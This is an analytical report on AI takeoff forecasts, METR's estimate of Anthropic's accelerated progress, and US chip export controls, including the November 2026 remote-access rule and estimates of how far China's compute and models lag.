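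OpenAI's statements are harder to compare. It says that practically all parts of the company use AI assistance. Neither that nor the 100-fold rise in internal coding inference mentioned earlier shows how much research AI completes on its own. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced staff can solve in hours or days. (The paper's authors include employees of both companies, as well as Davidson.)

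More automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. Sarma and colleagues point out that developers might need it just to keep up the current pace. Staff are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is better evidence because it measures the pace of progress itself. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including results for unreleased models, and let it interview staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* gives the main findings. On an index of Anthropic's own benchmarks, capabilities improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR widened the range to between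 1.3 and 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

METR concluded that growth in compute didn't explain the acceleration and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development. Taken literally, that means AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Some employees had estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Experiments and other bottlenecks that hold research back could explain the difference, but so could people overestimating how much AI helps them.

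Anthropic had previously reported no sustained doubling of its pace. METR's central estimate is just under a doubling, so the two findings don't clearly conflict, although METR's interval also includes much larger increases.

The result also fits Davidson's automation formula. If AI does 26% of research tasks, the formula implies that research output rises by a factor of between 1.35 and 2.5, and 1.7 is well within that range. This is only a loose test, because "leading" a piece of work isn't the same as automating a task, and the range would include almost any moderate speed-up.

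METR's estimate may be too high. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster. The ECI shows no similar acceleration over the past year, so it provides no independent support for a doubling. However, the ECI covers released models from all developers, so Anthropic could have sped up without moving the public frontier much.

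Outsiders can't check most of the evidence either. Diario Popular reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered its most useful supporting material. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to speed up. He also said METR had concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

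These findings count against both the aggressive and the conservative scenarios in the 2025 update. The aggressive scenario had AI doing all cognitive work by the end of 2026, which is very hard to reconcile with METR's account. In the conservative scenario, AI doesn't significantly speed up AI research until the early 2030s, but at Anthropic it already seems to have done so. The central scenario had AI able to automate at least 20% of research tasks by the end of 2026, which is close to Anthropic's 26%, if the two measures are at all comparable.

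### RAND's criticism and what would count against the framework

Sarma and colleagues argue that Davidson's assumptions about how quickly and how far AI will automate research are highly uncertain and "dominate the output". In Davidson's own tests, the compute requirement and the effective FLOP gap affected the results more. But those two inputs also determine how quickly automation spreads, so the criticism is largely fair. For example, in the update, one judgement about AI in 2024 alone moved the forecast by eight years.

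Critics also object that nobody has independently replicated the model or tested it systematically. The 2025 update did neither, because it reused the same model with different inputs. Several people have critically examined the assumptions, but replication would require building a separate model and checking whether it gives the same answer.

Different inputs can fit the same observations. One forecaster who tried the interactive model in 2023 set the requirement for full automation at 3 × 10^29 FLOP and the gap at two orders of magnitude. With those settings, the model projected that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. The 2025 update's requirement is more than 600 times higher, yet its central scenario gives a similar figure for 2026, so we can't tell from Anthropic's 26% which set of inputs is closer to the truth.

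Anthropic's figure counts somewhat against Davidson's original settings. If effective compute grew 12x a year from 10^27 FLOP in late 2024, the largest run would reach about 10^29 by the end of 2026. On Davidson's curve, AI needs 4 × 10^30 to do 5% of the economy's cognitive tasks, and about the same to do 20% of research tasks. If Anthropic's figure means roughly what Davidson meant by automation, AI reached that level with far less effective compute than he expected. That favours either a lower compute requirement for full automation or a wider gap between partial and full automation, which have opposite implications for the speed of takeoff.

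Some future results would be clearer evidence against the forecasts. At 12x a year, effective compute would pass the update's requirement in late 2029 and Davidson's in early 2033. If AI were still far from full automation in early 2033, Davidson's central estimate would be wrong. Several more OOMs without much improvement would suggest that compute was the wrong thing to measure. Forecasters would have to fix their estimate of algorithmic efficiency in advance, or they could blame any shortfall on slower algorithmic progress. Years of rapid improvement with no growth in training compute would also count against a model in which progress depends on the largest training run. A sudden leap from weak AI to human level would contradict the assumption of continuous progress.

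The feedback loop should be tested separately. If AI did most of the research at several developers and their progress didn't speed up, the loop would be much weaker than Davidson assumed. Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Those reports would show how much a shortage of experiments holds progress back.

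A single doubling can't show whether acceleration will continue. In Davidson's median simulation, algorithms improve about 1.2 times as fast five years before full automation as they did ten years before it, and 2.4 times as fast two years before it. A speed-up of 1.9 would fall between those points, but it would also appear if AI had doubled the pace once and the remaining human work then prevented any further gain. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, better AI still did not speed up research enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Repeating METR's measurement with the same index after another year or two would distinguish continuing acceleration from a one-time gain better than another rise in the share of code that AI writes.

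It is unclear whether takeoff has begun by Davidson's definition, which depends on the share of all paid cognitive work that AI could readily automate. The evidence from AI companies covers only work done at those companies.

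## Why governments chose chips as the point of control

Governments restrict chips for much the same reasons that forecasters count them. Frontier AI needs many chips, and they are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship and install. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes this argument in detail. It argues that a government can find, count and withhold compute much more easily than data, algorithms or talent, though it doesn't claim that compute matters more than they do.

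### What makes compute easier to control

Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs so much space and power. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and its owner needs a large building, permits and a grid connection. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centres with a capacity above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Satellites can spot such sites, though an owner could hide one underground. Satellite images also don't show what the chips inside are doing.

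Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Two developers can't use the same capacity at once, and a data centre can disconnect a customer. Nobody can cut off access to a published algorithm in this way, because it costs nothing to copy. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

Officials can count chips and measure each one's speed, memory and connections, so they can write rules with numerical limits. They have no comparable measure of talent. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Civil liberties also rightly limit how far a government can control what researchers do.

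Finally, very few companies can make advanced chips, so a government that wants to limit the supply has to influence only those few. Sastry and colleagues rate each input on these four properties, along with the trained model that comes out at the end:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
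| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are judgements, but the last column helps explain why a government might act before a model is trained rather than afterwards. A thief can copy a finished model and run it on relatively few chips, which are hard for a government to find.

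The approach has weaknesses too. Because algorithms keep improving, a fixed limit on chips constrains AI capabilities less each year. Some dangerous systems don't need many chips. Sastry and colleagues give specialised military AI as an example, which complicates the military justification some governments give for chip controls. Restrictions also give their targets a reason to smuggle chips or build their own supply chain.

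### Who holds each stage of the supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for AI. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre graphics chips at over 90%, using figures from 2023 and earlier. Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres, and Huawei is the leading designer in China.

Most of these designers own no factories and rely on TSMC in Taiwan. Its main rival for outside customers, Samsung in South Korea, had about 10% of the most advanced contract manufacturing in 2020. These two companies still matter most for controlling the supply. After the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, both began to pause shipments to the Chinese companies ByteDance and Baidu, according to a *Financial Times* report cited by the newsletter ChinaTalk.

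TSMC and Samsung in turn depend on ASML, a Dutch company. It is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of very short wavelength to print the finest circuit patterns. These machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. A factory might be able to make advanced chips with older equipment, but considerably less efficiently. The Dutch government licensed the sale of one machine to a Chinese customer in 2018, but under American pressure it let the licence lapse the next year, before ASML had shipped it.

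The three makers of high-bandwidth memory are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. A country that can't buy from them will struggle to produce competitive AI chips in quantity, even if it can obtain everything else.

No country controls the whole chip supply chain, and several of the most important companies are outside the United States. The US government applies its export controls to them through the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology or software. TSMC and ASML both rely on such technology. The US has also needed cooperation from its allies, and in 2023 the Netherlands and Japan introduced their own controls on chipmaking equipment.

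### Which countries have the compute

Estimates of each country's share of AI compute are rough and go out of date quickly. In 2025 Epoch AI found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power of the AI supercomputers it had identified, and China had about 15%. Its list covered only a minority of the world's AI compute, and it assigned each machine to the country where it was located, even if a foreign company used it.

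Counting chips by location would miss a good deal of the compute that Chinese developers can use, because Chinese companies rent many chips abroad. ChinaTalk estimates that in November 2026 they were renting the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s in other countries, or roughly a fifth of all the compute available to them. ChinaTalk warns that its figures are illustrative, but by that estimate the rented chips alone provide roughly as much compute as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

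### US controls from 2022 to early 2026

The current policy dates from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The rule also covered computers containing those chips and the equipment used to make the chips, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). At the time, BIS said China used such technology to build advanced weapons, make military decisions faster and more accurately, and commit human rights abuses.

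Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the change in strategy in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said the United States used to aim to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors in important technologies, but that this was no longer enough and it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips.

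His reasons were broader than AI. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the three groups of technologies that would matter most over the coming decade, and placed AI in the computing group alongside microelectronics and quantum information systems. He said advances in computing were producing scientific discoveries and economic growth and helping countries to modernise their armed forces. He also said sanctions had forced Russia's military to use chips from dishwashers, and concluded from this that export controls could wear down an adversary over time as well as keep technology out of its hands.

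Sullivan (2023), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*, defended the controls as narrow measures against countries intent on challenging the United States militarily. He later argued in *Foreign Affairs* that China does not meaningfully separate its military and civilian sectors, so civilian advances contribute directly to its security effort. This would explain why a policy with military aims also restricts sales to civilian companies, such as those that make video apps.

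BIS tightened the controls in October 2023. Nvidia had responded to the first rule by selling versions of its chips for China with slower chip-to-chip connections, which exempted them from the controls. The new rule removed that exemption. It also covered exports to third countries if the chips were for an organisation headquartered in China.

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-bandwidth memory to the list of controlled items and extended its authority over foreign-made goods (*Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions*, 2024). It also added 140 organisations to the Entity List, its list of foreign parties subject to licence requirements (*Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules*, 2024). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs says the aims were to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry (*The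 Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*).

Two more rules followed in January 2025, days before Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is subject to the AI controls unless they can show otherwise. The AI Diffusion Rule, which was far more ambitious, would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with terms that depended on the destination, the quantity and the buyer's security. It would also have controlled exports of the weights, or learned parameters, of some advanced models.

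The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this partly to protests from industry and from allied governments. BIS promised a replacement, which took a year and a half to appear.

In January 2026 BIS relaxed the controls on China itself. Its default had been to refuse licences for advanced AI chips, but it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 case by case, though China's government has blocked imports of the chip. The H200 is from the generation before Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so the new policy was close to the approach Sullivan had rejected in 2022. But according to ChinaTalk, when ByteDance and Alibaba applied to use 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, BIS returned the applications without acting on them.

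### The remote-access rule of November 2026

A company that can't import a chip may still be able to rent one. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that as BIS tightened its controls, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Data centres there sold the computing power to Chinese customers. The 2023 rule banned exports to third countries "for an entity" based in China, but BIS hadn't made clear whether this covered renting.

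On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the text of an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect three days later. Its main provision requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a significant amount of computing power. The same requirement covers data centres that give such access to companies based in Macau or in any other country under a US arms embargo, including Russia and Iran.

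BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, the figure ChinaTalk also reports.

Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, has about 2,000 times this much computing power. Even at the full speed given above, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used to train Grok 4. The threshold is therefore low enough to cover companies that mainly run models as well as those that train them. An operator can't avoid it by dividing customers among several sites that share computing work, because BIS counts linked data centres together.

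The other main provisions are:

- Data centres already above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future supplies.
- Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Shipments to American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter reports them.
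- Data centres need no licence for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show a user.
- Chip designers have fewer ways to show that their products fall outside the controls.
- BIS formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

The rule also applies to chips already installed abroad if their use changes. If a data centre in Malaysia stops renting machines to a local customer and rents them to a Chinese one instead, its owner may need permission from the US government, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a data centre won't identify its customers, its supplier must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects BIS to clarify this.

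BIS now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies in this way has been illegal since 2023, but its legal position is open to challenge. It had earlier advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. It had also supported a bill in Congress to regulate remote access, apparently assuming that it lacked the power to do so itself, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

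The agencies involved also seem to have disagreed about the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stated in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. WilmerHale sees this as a sign of a split within the government. How strictly BIS will enforce a rule that others wrote is uncertain, especially since it will decide licences case by case.

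Legal guides published in December mention no amendment to the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated 1 December, says that exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved organisations are involved. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026), published on 3 December, describes the rule as it was originally issued. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still revise the rule.

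### What other governments do with compute

Most governments put more effort into obtaining compute than into denying it to others. China is trying to build a supply chain that doesn't depend on the United States. In 2022 it launched the East Data, West Computing programme to build data centres in regions with cheap power, and in 2024 it created a third state fund for the chip industry, worth 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). It has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and rare earths, which gives it some ability to retaliate against American controls.

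Europe has ASML but relatively little AI compute. In 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. The same year, the British government promised to expand public research compute twentyfold by 2030. Neither programme is on the scale of American companies' spending. Their main purpose is to give domestic researchers and companies access to compute.

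Some laws use compute to decide which models to regulate, rather than to restrict who may buy chips. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties on the developer. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26, as did Biden's 2023 executive order, which also required companies to report large computing clusters. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Legislators chose compute because developers can estimate it before training begins, but algorithmic progress makes a fixed threshold less effective. If efficiency improves 3x a year, a model that needs 10^26 FLOP to train today will need only 10^25 in about two years.

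### Whether takeoff forecasts shaped the controls

People who follow AI forecasting sometimes assume that fear of a fast takeoff led the United States to restrict chips. Four different arguments could support the same policy, and only one depends on takeoff:

- The military argument is that advanced chips improve weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks.
- The commercial argument is that the leading country in chips and AI will gain the most wealth and influence.
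- The scaling argument is that more compute produces better AI, so less compute means worse AI.
- The takeoff argument is that AI will speed up AI research, so a small lead at the right time could become a very large one.

The official reasons for choosing chips are mostly military, with some commercial and scaling arguments. Sullivan's 2022 speech contains no forecast of when AI will reach any level of ability or how fast it will improve. In the November 2026 rule, BIS cites concerns about weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms. BIS also refers to the use of large amounts of computing power to train advanced models. This is a scaling argument, but it would apply at any speed of takeoff.

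The rule's constant use of the term "Super Intelligence" could mislead readers. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to use this name for artificial intelligence in official documents. The order, reproduced in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the term the existing legal definition of AI, which covers even an online shop's recommendation software. The term is therefore no evidence that officials expect what Bostrom called superintelligence.

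The dates also limit how much takeoff models could have influenced the first controls. Davidson published his model in 2023, after governments had introduced them. Cotra's 2020 report came before them, but it mainly forecast when transformative AI would arrive, not how quickly AI would advance around that time.

Forecasts could still have reached officials through the people advising them. Open Philanthropy, which published both reports, was the founding funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The centre's founding director, Jason Matheny, and one of its senior fellows, Tarun Chhabra, held senior technology posts in the Biden White House. These links show that the forecasters and the advisers had contact and a common funder, but not that a forecast changed a rule.

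Sastry and colleagues make a clearer written connection, citing Cotra and Davidson as examples of how governments could use compute data to predict which AI capabilities will exist in the coming years. But they mention the forecasts only briefly, in a passage about monitoring. They argue for compute as a point of control based on its four properties and its importance for capable models, so their argument would hold even if takeoff were slow. Their paper also appeared more than a year after the first controls.

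Officials have discussed the pace of AI more openly since then. In an October 2024 speech at the National Defense University, Sullivan said that experts disagreed about how AI would develop and that the government had to prepare for the whole range of possibilities. Ben Buchanan, Biden's adviser on AI, said in a March 2025 interview with Ezra Klein of the *New York Times* that he expected extremely capable AI within a few years, probably during Trump's term. That belief about timelines is compatible with any view of takeoff speed.

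Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. This is unusually direct evidence that a takeoff forecast reached a senior official. But the administration later allowed case-by-case sales of the H200, so it is hard to argue that the scenario made its chip policy stricter.

Some people outside government have made the takeoff argument explicitly. In a January 2025 essay defending export controls, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that AI will eventually help build better AI, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and has a commercial interest in such controls. The essay shows that the argument was available to policymakers, but not that they acted on it.

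Recent decisions have more obvious causes. The remote-access rule followed a scandal over the diversion of Nvidia chips to China, when the Commerce Department was under pressure to act. BIS has also suspended a related rule that would extend restrictions to companies at least half owned by organisations on its lists. The suspension and the US–China trade truce both run until 10 January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule*.

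There is little public evidence that takeoff models directly influenced chip controls. They may have influenced private advice, but military competition, the ordinary link between compute and AI capability, and trade politics are enough to explain the policy.

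## How much lead a chip restriction buys

One way to value a chip restriction is to work out how much longer the target has to wait for the same amount of compute. Suppose a country's compute grows by a factor of G each year and a restriction permanently removes a share f of it. The country then reaches any given level of compute later by:

delay in years = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln G

Losing a third of its compute delays a country by 4.4 months if compute grows 3x a year and by 7 months if it grows 2x, because faster growth makes up for the loss sooner. The delay rises faster than the share of compute removed. At 2x growth, losing two thirds causes a 19-month delay, well over twice as long as losing one third does.

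The delay stays constant only if the restriction leaves the growth rate alone. If growth falls from G₀ to G₁ a year, then after t years:

delay = t × (1 − ln G₁ / ln G₀)

Slowing a country's compute growth from 3x to 2.5x a year puts it two months behind its old path after one year and six months behind after three. A restriction that blocks the fastest-growing source of chips causes an immediate loss and then slower growth, so an estimate of the delay means little without a date. If the country's own factories later replace the missing chips, it returns to its old path and the lead disappears.

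### ChinaTalk's model of the November 2026 rule

ChinaTalk estimated the compute delay from the new US rule on renting chips abroad, meaning how much later Chinese firms reach a given level of compute because of the rule. If they reach a level in June that they would otherwise have reached in March, the delay is three months.

The model counts only chips in clusters of more than 2,000, because frontier training needs many chips working together. Rented chips make up about a fifth of all compute available to Chinese firms but a third of the compute that can train frontier models. That third is the 1.2 million H100-equivalents mentioned earlier. Chips made in China tend to be in smaller clusters.

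There is good reason to leave out small clusters. ChinaTalk's *China's Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* describes how Chinese companies and local governments rushed to buy chips without the expertise to run them, and put many in scattered, low-quality data centres. Some of these centres stood idle in 2024, while DeepSeek's chief executive repeatedly said his company was short of compute.

The largest unknown is how much of the rented compute the rule will stop. This uncertainty accounts for about half the spread in the model's results. Each additional 10 percentage points stopped adds a little over a month to the delay in China's frontier compute at the end of 2028. At that rate, stopping half of the rented compute would cause a delay of more than five months.

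The share of rented compute that the rule stops depends on how much the rule covers, how much BIS licenses anyway, and how much still reaches Chinese firms through intermediaries. Suppose, for illustration, that the rule covers 90%, BIS licenses a fifth of that, and 30% of the rest leaks. The rule then stops 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about half, because the three modest gaps together let the other half through.

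According to ChinaTalk, the rule covers nearly all visible rented compute of this kind. Geography should also help BIS, because three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants. However, much of this compute could fall under the exemption for recommender systems. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, that has a leading short-video platform. BIS will have to decide how much of that company's computing counts as recommending videos, and how to check.

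The model gives a higher rate than the simple formula. Ten percentage points of the rented compute is about 3.3% of China's frontier-usable compute, and losing that much at 2x annual growth sets China back only 0.6 months. The model's rate is probably higher because renting was growing faster than China's other sources of compute, so stopping it also lowers the growth rate.

### Where China's compute comes from

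Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, projected that the compute Chinese firms rent abroad would grow from about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back, but China’s AI chip crunch is far from over*. It expected China's total compute to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million H100-equivalents in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

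Without rented chips, the total would grow from 3.6 million to 6 million, about 1.7x instead of 1.9x. On those figures, ending all renting immediately would put China 4.5 months behind its expected path at the end of 2026 and 7 months behind a year later.

Estimates of how much compute each channel supplies vary considerably. The Hindustan Times reports IFP's estimate of each channel's share, and The Straits Times quotes the advisory firm Hutong Research. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, two analysts reached nearly the same total, one by counting chips and the other by adding up the workloads that Chinese companies run, though the second method involved more guesswork.

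| Estimate | Total (H100-equivalents) | Rented abroad | Smuggled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 2.7 to 2.8 million | More than a third | Not given |
| IFP, October 2026 | 4.6 million | Nearly a quarter | About a fifth |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | About 6 million (implied) | About a fifth | Not given |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | Not given | About 30% | Not given |

ChinaTalk's estimate of the share of compute that Chinese firms rent fell between April and November because ChinaTalk built a new model, not because the firms rented less. Capacity at the Malaysian and Indonesian sites that probably serve them grew by about 700,000 H100-equivalents from January to October. The delay from cutting off rented compute depends heavily on which estimate is used. If the firms' compute doubles every year, losing a fifth of it sets them back 3.9 months, while losing a third sets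 them back 7 months.

Smuggling is harder still to measure. At the upper end of Epoch AI's estimate, smugglers had supplied most of China's AI compute by the end of 2025. Partly because this leaves China's total compute uncertain, nobody can be sure what share of it a rule on renting would remove.

Chinese firms can also replace some of the computing power they lose. *China's AI runs on American chips*, by the AI-risk non-profit 80,000 Hours, reports that they bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI. These cards fall just below the limits in the export rules. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has looked for computing power in Europe. Enforcement can make a difference, though. When Malaysia began to require permits for exports of AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

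### Why a compute gap exceeds a capability gap

The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI compute as China. According to 80,000 Hours, researchers estimate that compute alone should put Chinese models about 13 months behind, yet on dozens of tests they trail by about six and a half. A version of the delay formula links these numbers. If R is the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's, and E is the yearly growth of effective compute, then:

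lag in years = ln R / ln E

With R at 16, a lag of 13 months implies that effective compute grows about 13x a year, close to the 12x in the 2025 update of Davidson's model. The important difference from the first formula is that E includes better algorithms as well as more chips.

A chip restriction delays capability by much less than it delays compute. If China's compute doubles every year, a six-month delay leaves it with about 30% less than it would have had. If effective compute grows 13x a year, that shortfall equals only 1.6 months of progress. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers improve their algorithms just as quickly with fewer chips. If running fewer experiments slows them down, the capability delay is longer. However, ChinaTalk warns that its own delay figure applies to compute and that the gap between models is probably narrower.

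Followers can also reach old levels of ability with less compute than the leader needed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated catch-up progress, described earlier, at 16x to 60x a year. If that replaces the usual 3x for algorithms, and the leader's training compute grows 5x a year, E is between 80 and 300. A 16-fold disadvantage in compute then produces a lag of six to eight months, close to the lag measured in the tests. This agreement is weak evidence, since both the catch-up rate and the compute ratio are rough estimates.

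Part of a follower's advantage comes from published work. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and developers everywhere have built on it. A follower also learns from a rival's success that a method is worth trying, which saves it some failed experiments. Developers outside China benefit too, because most leading Chinese developers let anyone download their best models.

### Learning from stronger models

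Followers can also catch up faster through distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models linked to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits architectural changes.

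IFP estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as quadrupling China's chips would. This is consistent with the lag formula, in which quadrupling China's chips reduces R from 16 to 4 and halves the lag. But the measured lag of six and a half months is also half the predicted 13 months. If IFP inferred the effect of distillation from that difference, its estimate would include everything else that helps a follower, such as published research and better engineering.

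Events in late 2026 offer a partial test, because American developers strengthened their defences against distillation at about the same time as the government restricted renting chips. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed that date. A person familiar with the matter partly blamed the new defences and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027.

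Limits on distillation and limits on renting chips affect different stages of training. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that limits on distillation would slow some developers sooner, because they use other models' outputs in post-training. Limits on renting affect the large pre-training runs behind new flagship models more. A developer can therefore keep improving an existing model for a while after it loses the chips to train the next one. Z.ai did something like this in November with GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says the new version performs as well as models three or four times larger.

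In a paper on AI leadership, Anthropic argues that closing the loopholes in export controls and stopping distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic would benefit commercially from both. The lower end is plausible, since the figures above imply a lag of 13 months from compute alone. If China also lost a third of its training compute, the compute ratio R would rise from 16 to 24 and the lag to about 15 months. A 24-month lag would require an R of about 170, unless something else slowed Chinese developers.

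### Measured lags

Using its capabilities index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models took an average of seven months to match American ones, with a range of four to 14 months. An estimate from a single pair of models is uncertain. For example, of two models from December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 152 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 145, a gap of about six months if scores rise 15 points a year. Epoch AI gives a range for each score, and taking opposite ends of those ranges puts the gap anywhere from one month to 13.

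Other comparisons mostly fall within Epoch AI's range:

| Comparison | Method | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and American models | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 months on average |
| Kimi K3 and American models | Joint US–UK government assessment of cyber capabilities | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Epoch AI's assessment | 6 to 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | DeepSeek's own statement | 3 to 6 months |
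| Open-weight models and the frontier | Mozilla's estimate, September 2026 | 3 to 6 months |

The government assessment is useful because the two governments tested a specific skill instead of relying on the developer's claims. Chris McGuire, a former US official, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Moonshot had compared Kimi K3 with the best American models. DeepSeek's estimate for V4, reported in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), is at the short end, as one might expect from the developer. Mozilla's estimate covers open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many but not all of these are Chinese.

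By late November there were signs that the gap was widening. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested it could reach nine months. On one general index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model scored 47. However, the organisation that runs the index had recently changed its tests, and Chinese models did worse on some of the new ones, including a measure of how often a model invents facts. New American models also came out at about the same time. The index alone can't show how much of the wider gap comes from chip controls, and the November rule is too recent to have had much effect on finished models.

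All these lags come from comparing models that developers have released or let others test. If American companies keep their best systems private for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is larger than the published one. Distillation can also make the gap look smaller, because a copied model may come closer to the original on familiar tests than on tasks it wasn't trained to do.

### The case that controls backfire

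Some critics argue that controls eventually make China stronger. Scarce chips force its developers to become more efficient, and the threat of losing American chips gives its government and companies a reason to make their own. American firms lose customers, and the US government loses influence over an industry that no longer depends on American suppliers.

DeepSeek is the usual example of the first effect. In January 2025 it released a model that competed with the best American ones, and it claimed to have spent only $6 million on training. Nvidia's market value fell by almost $600 billion in a day. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reports that export restrictions and tighter finance have led Chinese developers to focus on computational efficiency, for example by accepting less precise calculations that run faster and cost less. Kyle Chan told Congress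 that limits on compute and capital are among the reasons China also puts more effort into using AI widely and applying it in the physical world.

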